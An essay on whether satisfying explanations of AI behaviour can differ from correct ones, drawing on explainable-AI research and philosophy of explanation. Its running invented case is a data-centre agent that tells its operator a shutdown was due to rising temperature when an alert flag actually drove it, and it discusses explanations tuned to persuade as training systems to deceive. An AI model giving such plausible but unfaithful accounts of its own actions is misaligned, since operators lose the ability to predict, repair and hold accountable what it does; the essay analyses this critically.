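# Whether satisfying explanations of AI behaviour can conflict with correct ones

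## What makes an explanation satisfying and what makes it correct

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a given output. Miller (2018) recounts in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that work in the field was active in the era of expert systems, slowed, and revived when distrust began to limit the use of newer systems. People can judge these explanations by whether they are satisfying and whether they are correct. A satisfying explanation leaves its audience feeling that they understand and need not ask further. A correct explanation identifies what produced the behaviour, at whatever level of detail it adopts. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their "Meaningful" principle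 requires that the intended audience understand an explanation, and their "Explanation Accuracy" principle requires that it reflect how the system reached its output. They note that an explanation can be meaningful without being accurate.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI agent that runs a data centre shuts down a server rack. When the operator asks why, the agent answers that the temperature was rising. The temperature was rising, and the agent received the reading, but the reading had no effect on its decision. The decision depended only on a flag that shows whether a separate monitoring system is sounding an alert. Rising temperature is therefore the agent's stated reason, while the alert is the operative cause, meaning the factor that made the difference.

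Heat and alerts can combine in four ways (a "hot" rack here is one whose temperature is rising).

| Rack | Alert | What the agent does | What the stated reason implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Sounding | Shuts it down | Shut down |
| Hot | Silent | Leaves it running | Shut down |
| Normal | Sounding | Shuts it down | Leave running |
| Normal | Silent | Leaves it running | Leave running |

An operator who believes the stated reason will predict the agent correctly in the first and last rows and wrongly in the middle two. The middle two rows are rare, because heat usually sets off the alert, so the operator may not notice the errors for some time. Suppose that heat and alert coincide (both present or both absent) in 95% of logged episodes. The stated reason then fits 95% of the log, and an operator who checks ten episodes at random has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of finding no mismatch.

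In practice, the operator will probably not check cases at random. Miller reports that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, so the operator will ask about a shutdown but not about a hot rack that keeps running and whose alert has not gone off. That second mismatch is more dangerous because the operator is counting on the agent to protect the rack.

A longer log of the same kind would leave the operator about as confident as before. A better, counterfactual test would change one factor, hold the other fixed, and check whether the behaviour changes. The operator could mute the alert while a rack heats up, or sound it while the rack is cool, and a single trial of either kind would refute the stated reason. The 95% figure also describes the data centre rather than the agent. A technician could lower it overnight by changing the alert threshold, without touching the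 agent.

Heat did cause this shutdown, by triggering the alert that led to it. The agent's answer therefore counts as an explanation on the view of the philosopher David Lewis, quoted by Miller, that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. But the operator wanted to know what the agent responds to, and the answer is wrong about that. Theories of explanation differ on how much of a causal history an explanation may leave out or simplify.

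### Plausibility, faithfulness and justification

Researchers usually call the two standards plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility. People who could tell by reading an explanation whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The data-centre operator cannot tell from the sentence "the temperature was rising" that it is wrong.

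Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the reasoning it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a particular task or range of inputs.

Plausibility is a large part of what makes an explanation satisfying, but relevance also matters. Miller's survey found that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. In his example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Likewise, an operator who wonders why the agent shut the rack down rather than speeding up the fans may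 fully believe that the temperature was rising and still find that explanation unsatisfying. Miller adds that statistical generalisations tend not to satisfy people unless they come with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself.

A justification, on the definition Miller adopts, explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to describe how it was made. Rising temperature would justify shutting down a rack even if the agent had decided by tossing a coin. This makes the agent's answer easy to accept, even though the operator asked what caused the shutdown and was told why it was a good decision. Whether a justification can ever be enough is a separate dispute. A correct explanation can also accompany a bad decision. If the agent shut down the rack because of a false alert, the shutdown was a mistake, but "an alert was sounding" still correctly explains it.

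The agent could have explained the same shutdown in other ways. A printout of its parameters, with the arithmetic that turned the alert flag into a shutdown command, would be correct but would satisfy almost nobody on shift. "An alert was sounding, and I shut down any rack with an alert, whatever its temperature" is correct and would satisfy most operators, though it might also worry them. "The rack was due for replacement" is incorrect and would not satisfy an operator who knew the rack was new. The definitions therefore allow an explanation to be both correct and satisfying. In this case the agent could have given a short, clear and true answer, but it gave a different one.

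Published examples fall into the same classes. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, although its prediction depends on the number of days since the last medical visit. A physician might accept that explanation without further scrutiny. In their opposite case, a student asks a model for the value of 5! and a faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which teaches the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is plausible and useful. The second example is weaker because the two explanations answer different questions, and the student wants to know how factorials work, not how the model works.

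A correct explanation can also mislead because people misread it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighted words are a correct account of what the predictor received, and a reader will assume that their meaning determined the verdict. But the selector may already have computed a verdict and encoded it in the pattern of highlighting, for instance by marking many words for one class and few for the other. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the highlighting patterns without the words. For one system, it reached 69% accuracy on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% on news topics, where chance was 25%. They grant that this does not prove that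 the predictor used the signal, only that the design does not rule it out.

Their fictional film review is closer to the data centre case. The reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The word "Iran" leads the selector to a negative verdict, but the selector forwards the word "disappointed" because its training rewarded it for choosing the words that people would cite. "Disappointed" is a plausible reason that hides the actual one, which is revealed only when replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" reverses the verdict.

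### Kinds of AI explanation

The agent's answer to its operator is only one way to explain an AI system, and other methods could go wrong in different ways.

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to the outputs of a complex one and interpret in its place. The best-known method, LIME, fits a surrogate to the system's behaviour near a single input. Researchers often score surrogates by fidelity, the share of the original's decisions that the surrogate reproduces. An analyst who had the data centre's temperature readings but not its alert flags could offer the rule "shut down if hot" and report 95% fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this scoring method to the assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An agent that responded to heat and one that responded to alerts would behave alike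 in 95% of the log, for different reasons.

Feature attributions score each part of the input by its importance to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute the scores. Some methods delete or mask a part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Shapley methods, such as the widely used SHAP, estimate what a feature contributes across many combinations of the other features. For text, the scores are often shown as highlighted words. In the data centre example, masking the alert flag while leaving the temperature reading in place would reveal the actual cause.

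A self-explanation is a language model's written account of its own behaviour. The data-centre agent's remark about temperature is one if a language model drives the agent. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so it can shape the answer but does not necessarily do so. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the internal representations and computations that produce an output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that mechanistic interpretability is too complex for people without advanced expertise, while self-explanations are accessible to anyone and give a strong impression of transparency.

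Agents are harder to explain because they act over many steps, call tools and keep track of a changing state. *From Features to Actions* (2026) distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining such a sequence, and compares attribution methods with diagnostics based on the agent's execution log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) also builds its explanations from logs, so that an auditor can check them against a record. A log is more reliable than the agent's own account, but it may not show why the agent acted. The data-centre log, for example, would show that a temperature reading and an alert both arrived just before the shutdown command, but not which of them mattered.

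### What the operator wants it for

An operator who asks for an explanation usually wants to use it, most immediately to decide whether to accept the shutdown or bring the rack back up. To decide that, the operator needs to know whether the shutdown was sensible. The rising temperature is directly relevant to that question, whatever the agent's actual reason was.

Predicting the next action requires more. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. The heat account provides such a model, and it works until heat and alerts stop occurring together.

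An incorrect explanation is a bigger problem when it guides a repair. Suppose a false alert shuts down a rack at normal temperature. An engineer who believes overheating caused the shutdown will recalibrate the temperature sensors, and the next false alert will shut the rack down again. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the debugging of agents into recording what the agent observed and did, tracing a failure to a specific component or step, and turning the diagnosis into a fix, so a mistake in the tracing carries over to the fix.

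The choice of explanation also affects who is held responsible. If the shutdown did damage, the heat account implicates the team that set the agent's temperature limits, and the alert account implicates whoever maintains the monitoring system. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to reflect the model's reasoning. Because the explanation can have legal consequences, they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

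Whoever supplies the explanation can have purposes too. Miller notes that a designer may want to create trust where the user wants to understand, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation might then serve the designer better if it leads people to act in some positive way. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reject that aim. They argue that explanations should serve to inform users, "never to appease or convince them", because developers who optimise explanations to convince are in effect training the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. Their argument seems the stronger one wherever the user has no other check on the action, because a persuasive explanation sounds the same whether the shutdown was right or wrong.

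An explanation can improve people's decisions without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. Sun therefore treats utility as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

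### Whether, how often, and for which purpose

One coherent case is enough to show that the two standards can conflict, and the data centre seems to be one. Someone who holds that a false account never gives real understanding could object that the operator only felt satisfied, but the first standard measures that feeling.

How often they conflict is a matter for measurement, and the result depends on which situations the researcher samples. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If the observer's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the score is

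(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Suppose that an observer of the data centre predicts 60% of logged episodes correctly unaided, and 95% after hearing about the temperature. The heat account then scores 0.35 / 0.40, or about 0.88. Now test it on the four rows of the table in equal numbers, where an unaided guess is right half the time. The heat account is also right half the time, and scores zero. An account that named the alert would score 1 on both tests.

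Mayne and colleagues take their test inputs from real datasets because artificial changes often produce cases that could not occur, such as medically inconsistent patients. But real data may hold few cases in which one of two correlated factors appears without the other. On their measure, self-explanations from 18 models improved prediction, though between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer model.

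Whether a conflict matters depends on how often it occurs and what the explanation is used for. An error in one episode out of twenty may matter little to a manager who uses the heat account to estimate how many racks will be down on a warm day. But the account would mislead a safety engineer who wants to know whether the agent will protect the racks if the alert system fails. Without alerts, every rack that overheats falls in the second row of the table, where the heat account is wrong.

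## Theories of scientific explanation and whether one account can be both

In philosophy of science, the older theories of explanation define what makes an explanation correct and treat whether it satisfies its audience as a matter for psychology. Some later theories start from the person asking the question, and critics have objected that these theories allow bad explanations.

### Laws and causes

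Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the situation, a view philosophers call the covering-law model. In one of the paper's examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury dips before it rises. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that heat passes slowly through glass. It follows that the tube widens first, so the mercury drops, and then the mercury warms, expands and rises.

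The model has four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need at least one law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered replacing the truth condition with a requirement that the evidence strongly support the premises. They rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation until new evidence came in against it, whereas people would ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

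The data-centre agent's answer, "the temperature was rising", is a fragment of such an argument. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that everyday explanations leave parts out, and that people can sometimes fill them in. Here the missing part would be a law such as "the agent shuts down every rack whose temperature is rising". This law is false, because the agent leaves a hot rack running if its alert is silent. The answer therefore fails the condition of truth. The equivalent argument about alerts meets all four conditions, if a rule about one machine can count as a law.

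For Hempel and Oppenheim, whether an explanation satisfies its audience has no bearing on whether it is sound. They argued that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Physicists explain falling objects, which everyone has seen, by a law of gravitation that is much less familiar. Some biologists explained life by a "vital force", which sounds familiar but supports no predictions. Empathy is also an unreliable guide. If a town's morale collapses after heavy bombing, people feel that they understand why, but they would feel the same if the town had become defiant. Hempel and Oppenheim were also wary of motives that someone supplies after the action. They accepted these only if the motive could be tested for and a general law connected it to the action. An AI agent that explains itself after a shutdown is also supplying motives after the action, and its operator may have no way to test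 for them and no general law that connects them to what the agent did.

The best-known counterexample to the model, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With a 10-metre pole and the sun at 30 degrees, we can deduce a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and this is a good explanation of the shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan θ. This second deduction has true premises, uses the same laws and is just as testable, so it meets all the model's conditions. But nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

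The data centre would raise a similar problem if heat and alerts always occurred together. "The agent shuts down every hot rack" would then fit every episode, and the heat account would seem to pass the model's test. A defender of the model could reply that this generalisation is not a law, because it would fail as soon as somebody muted the alert. That seems right, but it makes the defence depend on a causal claim about what an intervention would change.

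Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation has to trace causes. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* summarises Salmon's 1984 account, in which a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A torch beam that passes through a red filter stays red from there on, but a shadow that passes over a red patch of wall does not stay red afterwards. Causal processes interact when they meet and one changes the other, as when two particles collide. To explain an event is to show where it fits in the network of processes and interactions. On this account, a flagpole's shadow cannot explain the pole's height, because the shadow forms when the pole blocks sunlight, and no process runs back from the shadow to fix the height.

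Salmon's account is less able to identify which of the many processes leading to an event mattered. A cue that strikes a billiard ball passes on momentum and a smear of blue chalk. Both are marks, but only the momentum explains why the ball reached the pocket. Likewise, the temperature reading and the alert both reached the agent along wires that could carry a mark, but only changing the alert would have changed the agent's decision. Later causal theories, notably James Woodward's, build this counterfactual test into the definition of a cause. The same test would have let the operator refute the heat account.

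Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that Hempel's and Salmon's models both apply to neural networks, however complex, as they would to anything else. Páez disagrees. He argues that a list of one network's weights is not a general law, because it describes one artefact, and that the numbers that pass between artificial neurons are not physical quantities that could carry a mark. He is less convincing when he adds that nobody can verify the weights. Different sets of weights can fit the same training data equally well, as he points out, but a developer can still read off the weights of the system in use.

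Neither Hempel's nor Salmon's theory shows how an explanation can be both correct and satisfying. Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that both men regarded understanding as a psychological by-product that philosophers could leave aside once they had the right theory of explanation.

### What the questioner wanted to know

Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of scientific explanation, describes early objections to the covering-law model by philosophers who studied ordinary language. Michael Scriven held that a freezing night and a lack of antifreeze completely explain a burst radiator. In his view, people can use the law that water expands when it freezes to defend this explanation against a challenge, but the law isn't a missing part of it.

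Bromberger looked at what explaining does for the listener. In his account, a person is in a "p-predicament" about a question if they believe it has a right answer but can think of no answer without a decisive objection. Someone who wonders why kettles hum just before they boil may well be in this predicament, but someone who doesn't know the height of Kilimanjaro is not, since they can think of plenty of numbers that might be right. A good explanation gets people out of the predicament, but a false one can too. For example, an operator who hears that the temperature was rising now has an answer with no obvious objection. According to Salmon, Bromberger conceded that his analysis did not supply criteria for what makes an explanation correct.

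Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made the questioner part of the theory itself. For him an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question consists of three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

The topic, Pₖ, is the fact being asked about. The contrast class, X, contains the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. Depending on the contrast class, "Why is this conductor warped?" might mean why this conductor and not that one, or why it warped and didn't keep its shape. Depending on the relevance relation, the questioner might want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible, such as a magnetic field, or the function that the warping serves in the power station. Someone who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, that the alternatives are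 false and that A is true. The word "because" means only that A stands in the relation R to the topic and its contrast class.

Van Fraassen tells a story to show how much an explanation can depend on context. A guest asks his host, a chevalier, why the tower on the estate casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The chevalier replies that he built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the height determines the shadow. That night a housemaid gives the guest a different reason for the height. She says the chevalier had murdered a maid he loved and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In this context the shadow seems to explain the height.

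But the chevalier wished for the shadow before he built, and that wish led him to build so high. Hempel and Oppenheim had already made this point about purposes in general. An action is caused by a person's desire for a goal and belief that the action will help, not by the goal itself, which may never be reached. So the story shows that a new question can call for a new answer, but it does not reverse the direction of causation.

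Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that the theory places no limit on R. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's example, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year, and takes R to be astrological influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an answer. More generally, if R is defined to hold only between a chosen truth and the topic, that truth becomes the only explanation. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that on this theory "almost anything can explain almost anything".

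Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that the objection overlooks van Fraassen's requirement that a factor be scientifically relevant before context can pick it out. Astrology is not accepted science, so the proper response is to reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Kitcher and Salmon also argued that if van Fraassen adds strong enough constraints, he must accept that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he would not want to do. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can judge which relations are objective only by using their accepted theories.

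Relying on accepted theory to rule out explanations may be good enough for gases and planets. It is a poor safeguard for a newly installed AI agent, because there may be no accepted theory of what the agent responds to. The operator probably believes that such systems monitor the temperature, and that belief would allow the explanation that cites the heat. Lloyd and Anderson accept the parallel consequence for astrology. On the pragmatic account, someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject a request for an astrological explanation.

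Van Fraassen offers ways to rank the answers that qualify, although he is less confident in this part of the theory. One is screening off. A fact P screens off a fact A from the topic if, given P, adding A does not change the topic's probability. In his example, a university admitted women at a lower rate than men, but only because women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Within each department, the rates were about equal. The fact that Janet applied in history therefore screens off the fact that she is a woman, and is the more telling explanation of her rejection.

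The same calculation works on the data-centre log. Suppose that in 100 episodes heat and alert occurred together 20 times, heat alone twice, the alert alone three times, and neither 75 times. The agent shut down 20 of the 22 hot racks, or 91%, and every rack with an alert, hot or not. The alert therefore screens off the heat, but not the reverse. An operator who had recorded both factors could find the better explanation without experimenting on the agent. But if heat and alert had coincided in all 100 episodes, each would have screened off the other, and the operator could not have told from the log which explanation was better.

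### Feeling, skill and loveliness

None of this gives the operator a reason to trust the feeling of having understood. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor guide to truth because it owes much to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once the outcome is known, that one could have foreseen it. Both biases can make a false explanation as satisfying as a true one. Astronomers who believed the sun went round the earth presumably felt they understood the planets.

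Henk de Regt replied that scientists need a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning one they have the skill to use, and that scientific understanding is not a feeling. A physicist who finds a theory of gases intelligible can see, before doing any exact calculation, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. Páez relates De Regt's example of a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand how. De Regt also holds that standards of intelligibility change. Seventeenth-century physicists thought that bodies could act on each other only by contact, but after Newton's success their successors accepted action at a distance.

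By this test, an operator who believes the heat account understands the agent badly, however confident they feel, because the account gives wrong predictions whenever there is heat without an alert or an alert without heat. De Regt's standard is useful because it concerns the audience, yet an audience can fail to meet it. It does not make the feeling of understanding good evidence of understanding, and on that point De Regt and Trout disagree less than they seem to. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee truth either, since De Regt does not require a usable theory to be true, and the heat account is very easy to use and its predictions are usually right.

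Peter Lipton drew a related distinction in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991). The likeliest explanation is the one with the best support, while the loveliest is the one that would, if true, provide the most understanding. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive powers" is likely but provides little understanding. A conspiracy theory that ties together many odd events is lovely but unlikely. Lipton thought that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that they can be right to do so. This works only if true explanations tend to be lovelier than their false rivals. That may be so among hypotheses that have survived much testing. It is less clear why it would be so for an AI agent's answers, particularly if the agent's developers selected those answers for how well people liked them.

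### Choosing from the causal history

David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give part of its causal history. On this account, it seems an explanation can be both correct and satisfying, because the audience's interests determine which of the correct answers to give. Lewis used the example of a car crash, whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, among many others. Nobody could list them all, but a road engineer and a police officer could each get a true answer about the part that interests them.

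Peter Railton made a similar proposal. He imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that contains everything relevant to an event, and judged actual explanations by how much they reveal about that text. Salmon later thought this could give the pragmatic theory the objectivity he believed it lacked. Lloyd and Anderson argue that the combined account and van Fraassen's, properly read, lead people to request, give and judge explanations in the same way. If they are right, the two sides disagree mostly about what "objective" means, and both can accept that truth and relevance limit which explanations can be chosen before the audience's interests are considered.

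In the data centre case, however, Lewis's pool of eligible factors includes the heat, which is the wrong answer, because the heat did set off the alert. The operator asked what the agent responds to, so the pool must include only factors that would have changed the agent's decision if someone had altered them while holding its other inputs fixed. In van Fraassen's terms, the operator's question sets the relevance relation R, and the explainer may not quietly loosen it to allow a more welcome answer.

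An explanation that cites only true causes can still mislead, because whoever gives it chooses which causes to include. If the company that sold the tyre explains the crash, it will probably mention the ice and the alcohol but not the tyre, and everything it says may be correct. A listener has some protection if they can ask whether the crash would have happened with a new tyre, but much less if they get only a single written explanation.

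The proposal also assumes that the pool contains something the audience can understand. If an agent's decision depended slightly on each of thousands of inputs, any short selection would leave out nearly everything that mattered, and the full account would satisfy nobody. Whether neural networks work like this internally is an empirical question. Where they do, people turn to simplified models that are false in some respects, so it matters how false an account can be and still explain.

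### Rationalisation or idealisation

Critics who call explanations of AI mere rationalisations usually target surrogate models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who say that the reasons such methods produce are not necessarily the system's actual reasons or causally related to them, and who call the result "ersatz understanding". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, goes further and says that such explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary.

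Fleisher restates the objection as an argument. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model, and it sometimes gives different outputs. An explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide much understanding, so surrogates don't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that the conclusion follows, because successful scientific models have the same defects. They contain idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that help people understand.

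His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. Physicists derive it by treating molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. There are no such molecules. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a reflects the attraction between the molecules and b the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the simple law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the corrected one 0.981, a difference of about 0.4%. In a quarter-litre container the figures are 98 and 61. In the large container, attraction and size make almost no difference, and a student who sees physicists ignore them learns something true about the gas. In the small one they matter a great deal. Physicists know roughly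 where the simple law stops working.

Fleisher names three benefits that help to distinguish idealisations from plain mistakes. Idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp. They flag factors that make no difference, often by setting them to zero. They also focus attention on one causal pattern by suppressing others, even real ones. For instance, vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model of repeated exchanges in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. The model leaves out finite numbers and sexual reproduction, which affect real bats, because they obscure the long-run benefit of sharing. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME, whose surrogate models are simple linear equations. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though LIME's equation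 was nothing like the classifier's computation.

These idealisations all leave out or distort something, but they keep a factor that made a difference. Temperature raises the pressure of a gas in a sealed container, and repeated exchange rewards sharing. The heat account of the data centre leaves out the only factor that mattered to the agent and replaces it with one that the agent ignored. The rule "shut down if hot" is therefore a rationalisation, however simple it is and however well it fits the log. Fleisher's own theory supports this verdict, because it requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns, which he describes in terms of what happens when someone intervenes.

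So Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that surrogates cannot explain, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. That depends largely on how its makers built it. LIME varies the inputs and records how the output changes. If it could vary both heat (h) and alert (a), each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, it would find that the output equals 0·h + 1·a, which is correct. If it could vary only heat, it could not detect the alert's effect. Fleisher concedes that LIME and the rival method SHAP may disagree about which features mattered most, that some methods are vulnerable to adversarial attack, and that successful uses may be rare now. He claims only that no argument of principle rules out successful uses.

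Another weakness in the comparison with physics is that the audiences differ. Readers take a zero to mean that a factor is unimportant only if they recognise that the zero is literally false. Physics students know that molecules take up space. A loan applicant who sees a chart of important features with no bar for existing debts may conclude that debts could never have affected the decision, when LIME tested only small changes around that one application. Both have received an idealisation, but the applicant doesn't know it and is likely to be more satisfied than the explanation warrants. For a related reason, Fleisher writes that if a lender cites low income to justify a refusal, low income had better be what drove the decision.

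Páez thinks that an explanation, in the traditional sense, has to be true, and that this condition is impossible to meet for opaque models. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. An underground railway map, for example, changes the distances between stations to make the network easier to follow, but it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. A surrogate model likewise has to fit the original well enough, be comprehensible to its intended users and come with a clear statement of its limits. Páez warns that accounts designed around users' preferences tend to be oversimplified, and that misleadingly simple ones can lead to dangerous actions.

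Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an account can contain and still provide understanding. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down a house when the cause was faulty wiring, and who therefore doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to work out why a bridge collapsed. It would be odd to deny that the engineer could understand the collapse. Both judgements seem right, and they are compatible, because Newton's equations are only slightly wrong about forces that did break the bridge, whereas vandals played no part in the fire. An account can be inexact about how a factor worked and still provide understanding, but it has to name a factor that was at work. This requirement applies whether the goal is called understanding or explanation.

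### True of the model and true of the world

Scientists often want more from an explanation than an account of the model. They train a model on medical or economic data, ask which features drive its predictions, and read the answer as a finding about the disease or the economy. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful to it. They write the chain as

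f ← h* ← g*,

where f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Researchers establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

Their first case comes from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who examined neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Maps of the regions that drove the predictions highlighted parts of the body, but also the edges of the images and the markers that label left and right. The maps were accurate, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers indicated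 the source and therefore the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Tests at new hospitals exposed that error, but they would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease at every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray might be such a feature. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions for every patient X-rayed in the usual way, so collecting more of the same data would not help. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to deliberately position a sick patient the way healthy patients usually are, much as the data-centre operator would have to mute an alert while a rack heats up.

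The last case involves no misleading features. Two models can produce the same output for every input through different internal steps, just as a program that looks up factorials in a table can match one that multiplies. Suppose both models match the phenomenon perfectly, but only one works as the phenomenon does. Faithful explanations of the two models score equally on reliability and faithfulness, but only one describes the phenomenon's real structure, so a scientist who believes that one is right by luck. The argument seems sound, though it follows almost directly from what the two measures compare. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world if scientists combine it with other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory.

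Radiologists are likely to look for such evidence when a map highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray. They have less reason to look when it highlights the lung, where they expect the disease, although in both cases the map shows only what the network used.

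## Whether a good reason can replace the actual one

People who hear the reason they expected seldom ask whether it was the actual one. Sometimes this may do no harm. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a reason for an action relates to the action itself, and their distinctions help to show when a good reason can replace the actual one.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In the 1950s many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons were causes. They thought that giving someone's reason for an action makes sense of the action by fitting it into a pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises an arm near a junction. We understand the movement once we see that the driver is about to turn, knows the rule about signalling and is therefore signalling.

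Donald Davidson replied in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), that the pattern shows only that the driver had a reason to raise an arm. The driver may still have raised it to wave to a friend. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Davidson concluded that causation separates these cases from ordinary ones. By a reason he meant a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude and a belief. Someone who wants light and believes that the switch will provide it flips the switch for that reason only if the want and the belief cause the flipping.

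Davidson's main ground for treating reasons as causes was that nobody had offered another account of "because", so a good rival account would weaken his argument. He also answered several objections, including that causes require laws and no strict laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson pointed out that a bystander can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may be stated in quite different terms. Davidson therefore required less of an explanation than Hempel and Oppenheim did. This helps with AI, since an engineer can establish that an alert caused a shutdown without being able to say how the agent's network works.

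Another objection was that people know their own reasons directly but need evidence to know about causes. Davidson agreed that people usually need no evidence for their own reasons, but thought they could still be wrong about them. In his example, someone poisons Charles, who is in pain, both to end his suffering and to be rid of him. The poisoner could be mistaken about which of these motives led to the act.

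According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant. He never completed it, because a reason can cause the action it favours in the wrong way. For example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on the rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action.

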